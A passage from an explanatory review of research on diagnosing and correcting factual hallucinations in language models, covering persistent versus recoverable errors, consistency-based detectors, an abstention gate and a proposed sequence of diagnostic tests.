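Adding external knowledge worked better on persistent errors. The three methods that do this corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they detected. Even if they detected all 360 in the example, they would correct only about 72. Kim and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact.

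This is a reason to try rewording first, since it takes little effort and may make a document search unnecessary. Researchers often skip this step. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination. Of the papers they traced to a conclusion that outside knowledge was needed, about three-quarters had never tested whether the errors persisted after rewording.

### Whether the result is circular

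Persistent errors are defined as errors that rewording fails to correct, so the finding that they are hard to correct may seem circular. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods used neither the rewordings nor the labels. The gap also appeared with methods that don't reword anything, such as those that read or alter the model's internal activity.

The reply answers the simplest form of the objection, but the labels still partly measure how close a model already was to the right answer. Replacing each question with a random rewording would correct roughly 13–17% of recoverable errors, judging by the typical question, and no persistent ones. The uncertainty methods corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected and 3.9% of the persistent ones. They seem to do better than random rewording, but random rewording alone would produce a large part of the gap between the two kinds of error.

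The results for external knowledge also suggest that difficulty explains the difference. Documents helped less with persistent errors than with recoverable ones, although they should help at least as much because they do not depend on what a model has stored. The documents may not have contained the facts the model needed, and facts that are obscure in training data are probably harder to find in documents too. Separating the effect of the kind of error from that of difficulty would require comparing recoverable and persistent errors on equally obscure facts.

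Persistent errors are harder to correct, but the labels can identify the most effective remedy only if that remedy changes with the kind of error. When Kim and colleagues grouped methods by the stage at which they act, external knowledge worked best on both kinds. On that comparison, the label would help only to save money, by showing when a cheaper method might be enough.

Another grouping of the methods gives some evidence that the best remedy depends on the kind of error. The methods that take account of rewording corrected more recoverable errors than any other group, but almost no persistent ones. However, the group contains only two methods. One of them, SECA, began as a technique for finding rewordings that make a model err, so its success on recoverable errors is the result most open to the charge of circularity.

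### Signs of uncertainty

Different signals of uncertainty suit different kinds of error. Kim and colleagues found that verbal signals (doubt expressed in the answer) were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting persistent errors. Signals from the model's internal activity detected persistent errors best. Methods that compare the meaning of several sampled answers corrected the most recoverable errors. Each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group.

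The seven uncertainty methods also gave their highest error scores to answers in which the model expressed uncertainty. A detector can therefore score well by flagging answers whose doubt a reader could already see. When the model was invited to say "I don't know", the methods missed half of the few persistent errors that remained.

Agreement between samples is especially misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that recurred with the same meaning in all 15 additional samples. In larger models from the Llama and Qwen families, other errors were much rarer, but these repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. A detector that measures disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is barely better than chance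 at best.

These errors may not be persistent in Kim's sense, because Tan's team repeated the question in the same words. A second model can still help detect them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues gave each answer to a second model and combined a probe on that model's activity with a probe on the first model's, which raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

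### Why the shares differ in larger models

Kim's figures do not apply to the leading models. In the Wikipedia study by Calderon and colleagues, encoding failures made up about a quarter of the facts that GPT-5 still did not know after reasoning, and about an eighth for Gemini 3 Pro. The 36% share of persistent errors in Kim's study is higher partly because its models are much smaller and leave far more facts unstored.

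The questions also differ, because Kim's team drew some of them from SimpleQA, on which models do much worse than on the Wikipedia facts Calderon's team used. Calderon's team counted a fact as unknown if a model failed any one of four questions about it, while Kim's team counted single wrong answers.

The tests of storage can also give different results for the same fact. Suppose a model gives the right year only after reading the passage that surrounds it on Wikipedia. This would count as a retrieval failure in Calderon's test but as a persistent error in Kim's re-asking test, because rewording the question adds no context. Conversely, a single lucky guess makes an error recoverable in Kim's test but would not pass Calderon's, which requires a majority of right answers.

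The two studies' findings on wording can both be true, although they also seem to conflict. Calderon's team found no significant effect of wording, but compared only overall success rates. Kim's team found that most errors can be corrected by some change of wording, instruction or decoding setting. An engineer is therefore unlikely to find a single phrasing that works better overall, and would have to try several phrasings of each question and find a way to pick the right answer.

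### A gate for unsupported answers

Another approach withholds doubtful answers instead of correcting them. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) describes a factual error as a misclassification in which a system takes text that the model generated from learned patterns and releases it as if evidence supported it. This resembles a failure of reality monitoring in people, though Hintsanen claims only a functional similarity.

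The gate computes a score from three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

*A* is the agreement among three sampled answers, *P* is how closely the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. If *S* is above 0.55, the system abstains.

Hintsanen tested the gate on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. It never blocked an answerable question, but when two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still gave an answer 70% of the time. Suppose one source dates Hodgkin's prize to 1963 and the other to 1964. If a model always answers 1963, its answers will be consistent and will appear in the supplied text. Hintsanen's lowest reported values for such cases are *A* = 0.67, *P* = 0.46 and *C* = 0.26, which give a score of 0.54, just low enough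 to pass.

A written instruction to abstain had the opposite weakness. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stopped answering the questions with contradictory sources, but they also declined one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen concludes that the best system combines the instruction with the gate. But for both GPT-4o models, the instruction alone did as well as the combination, with 98% of responses correct. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the gate reduced the errors from three in 50 to two.

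The gate made more difference in a second test, which used 100 questions with no supplied text. The instruction alone made GPT-3.5 Turbo abstain on 62 of them, and the gate raised this to 100. But Hintsanen counted every answer in this test as an error, even a true one. With no supplied text, *C* is zero, and an answer passes only if *A* and *P* add up to at least 1.35. The gate may suit a system whose answers must all come from documents, but it would suppress much of what a model correctly recalls. It also needs about 22 model calls per question.

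### A diagnostic sequence

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes choosing a remedy based on the pattern a detector finds, then running the same detector again and passing unresolved cases to a person. The plan's weakness is that a detector that misses a confident error once may well miss it again. Direct tests of the cause are slower but more informative.

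Most of these tests require someone who knows the right answer, so they suit an engineer who collects known errors, diagnoses them and changes the system more than a user with a single doubtful reply. A user could ask ten times and take the most common answer, but it could easily be wrong, because the right answer to a typical recoverable question appears in only about one rewording in six to eight. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity are not yet a substitute. In the 2024 study by Simhi and colleagues, such classifiers distinguished between errors on known facts, errors on unknown facts and right answers with about 50–70% accuracy, when chance was 33%.

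The sequence below starts with the cheapest changes. As a whole it is untested. Suppose a model has entered 1963 for Hodgkin's prize in a form:

| Test | Remedy if the test succeeds | Evidence | Cost of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the year optional and allow "I don't know" | Keep the option and look up the year | Tested | The model withholds a year it has stored |
| 2. Ask in about ten other wordings | Reword the question or let the model reason first | Tested on small models | A lucky guess passes for stored knowledge |
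| 3. Supply surrounding text that does not reveal the year | Add context or let the model reason first | Tested on sets of facts; inferred for single errors | The company pays for a document search it did not need, or skips one it did |
| 4. Mention chemistry and insulin, which fit Hodgkin but not Goeppert Mayer | Keep the distinguishing details in the prompt | Inferred | The details help for another reason, and the same fix fails elsewhere |
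| 5. Ask a model from another developer | Check a source if the answers differ | Tested for detecting errors; inferred for diagnosis | Both models repeat the same mistake |
| 6. Supply a document that states the year | Connect the model to reliable documents | Tested | The document lacks the year and the model answers from memory |

Removing the pressure comes first because it takes almost no effort, although an escape option helped many open models only a little. If the model now abstains, it may still have stored the year, so an engineer should continue with the next two tests before treating the error as ignorance. Abstention also has a drawback, since Llama lost many correct answers when researchers trained it to refuse.

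In the second test, one right answer is weak evidence, particularly for a year. An engineer could reasonably require the model to answer 1964 to several wordings of the question before calling the error recoverable, though Kim and colleagues did not test a stricter rule. The third test can find stored facts that rewording misses. Calderon's team spent about $500 to profile a leading model on 2,150 facts, or roughly 23 cents per fact, so the test is affordable for a sample of errors but expensive for every question. If the passage prompts the model to give the right year, letting the model reason is a sensible remedy, because reasoning recovered many more of the facts that had passed this test than of those that had failed it.

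Only the fourth test depends on the idea of conflation, and it has the weakest support. Removing a misleading word often helped models choose between two scientists or musicians, and decoding against overshadowing corrected some invented facts. But the fourth test adds a distinguishing detail, and neither of these methods does.

A second model is useful when the first keeps giving the same wrong year, since models often differ in the errors they repeat. If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show why.

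The last test works only if the document contains the year. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) recommends checking document systems with "canaries", questions whose answers someone has confirmed are not in the documents. A system that answers them is drawing on the model's stored knowledge, even if the answer is right. If the document states the year and the model still enters 1963, the problem is how the model uses the text, and adding documents is unlikely to help. The company would do better to have a person or a program compare the form with the document.
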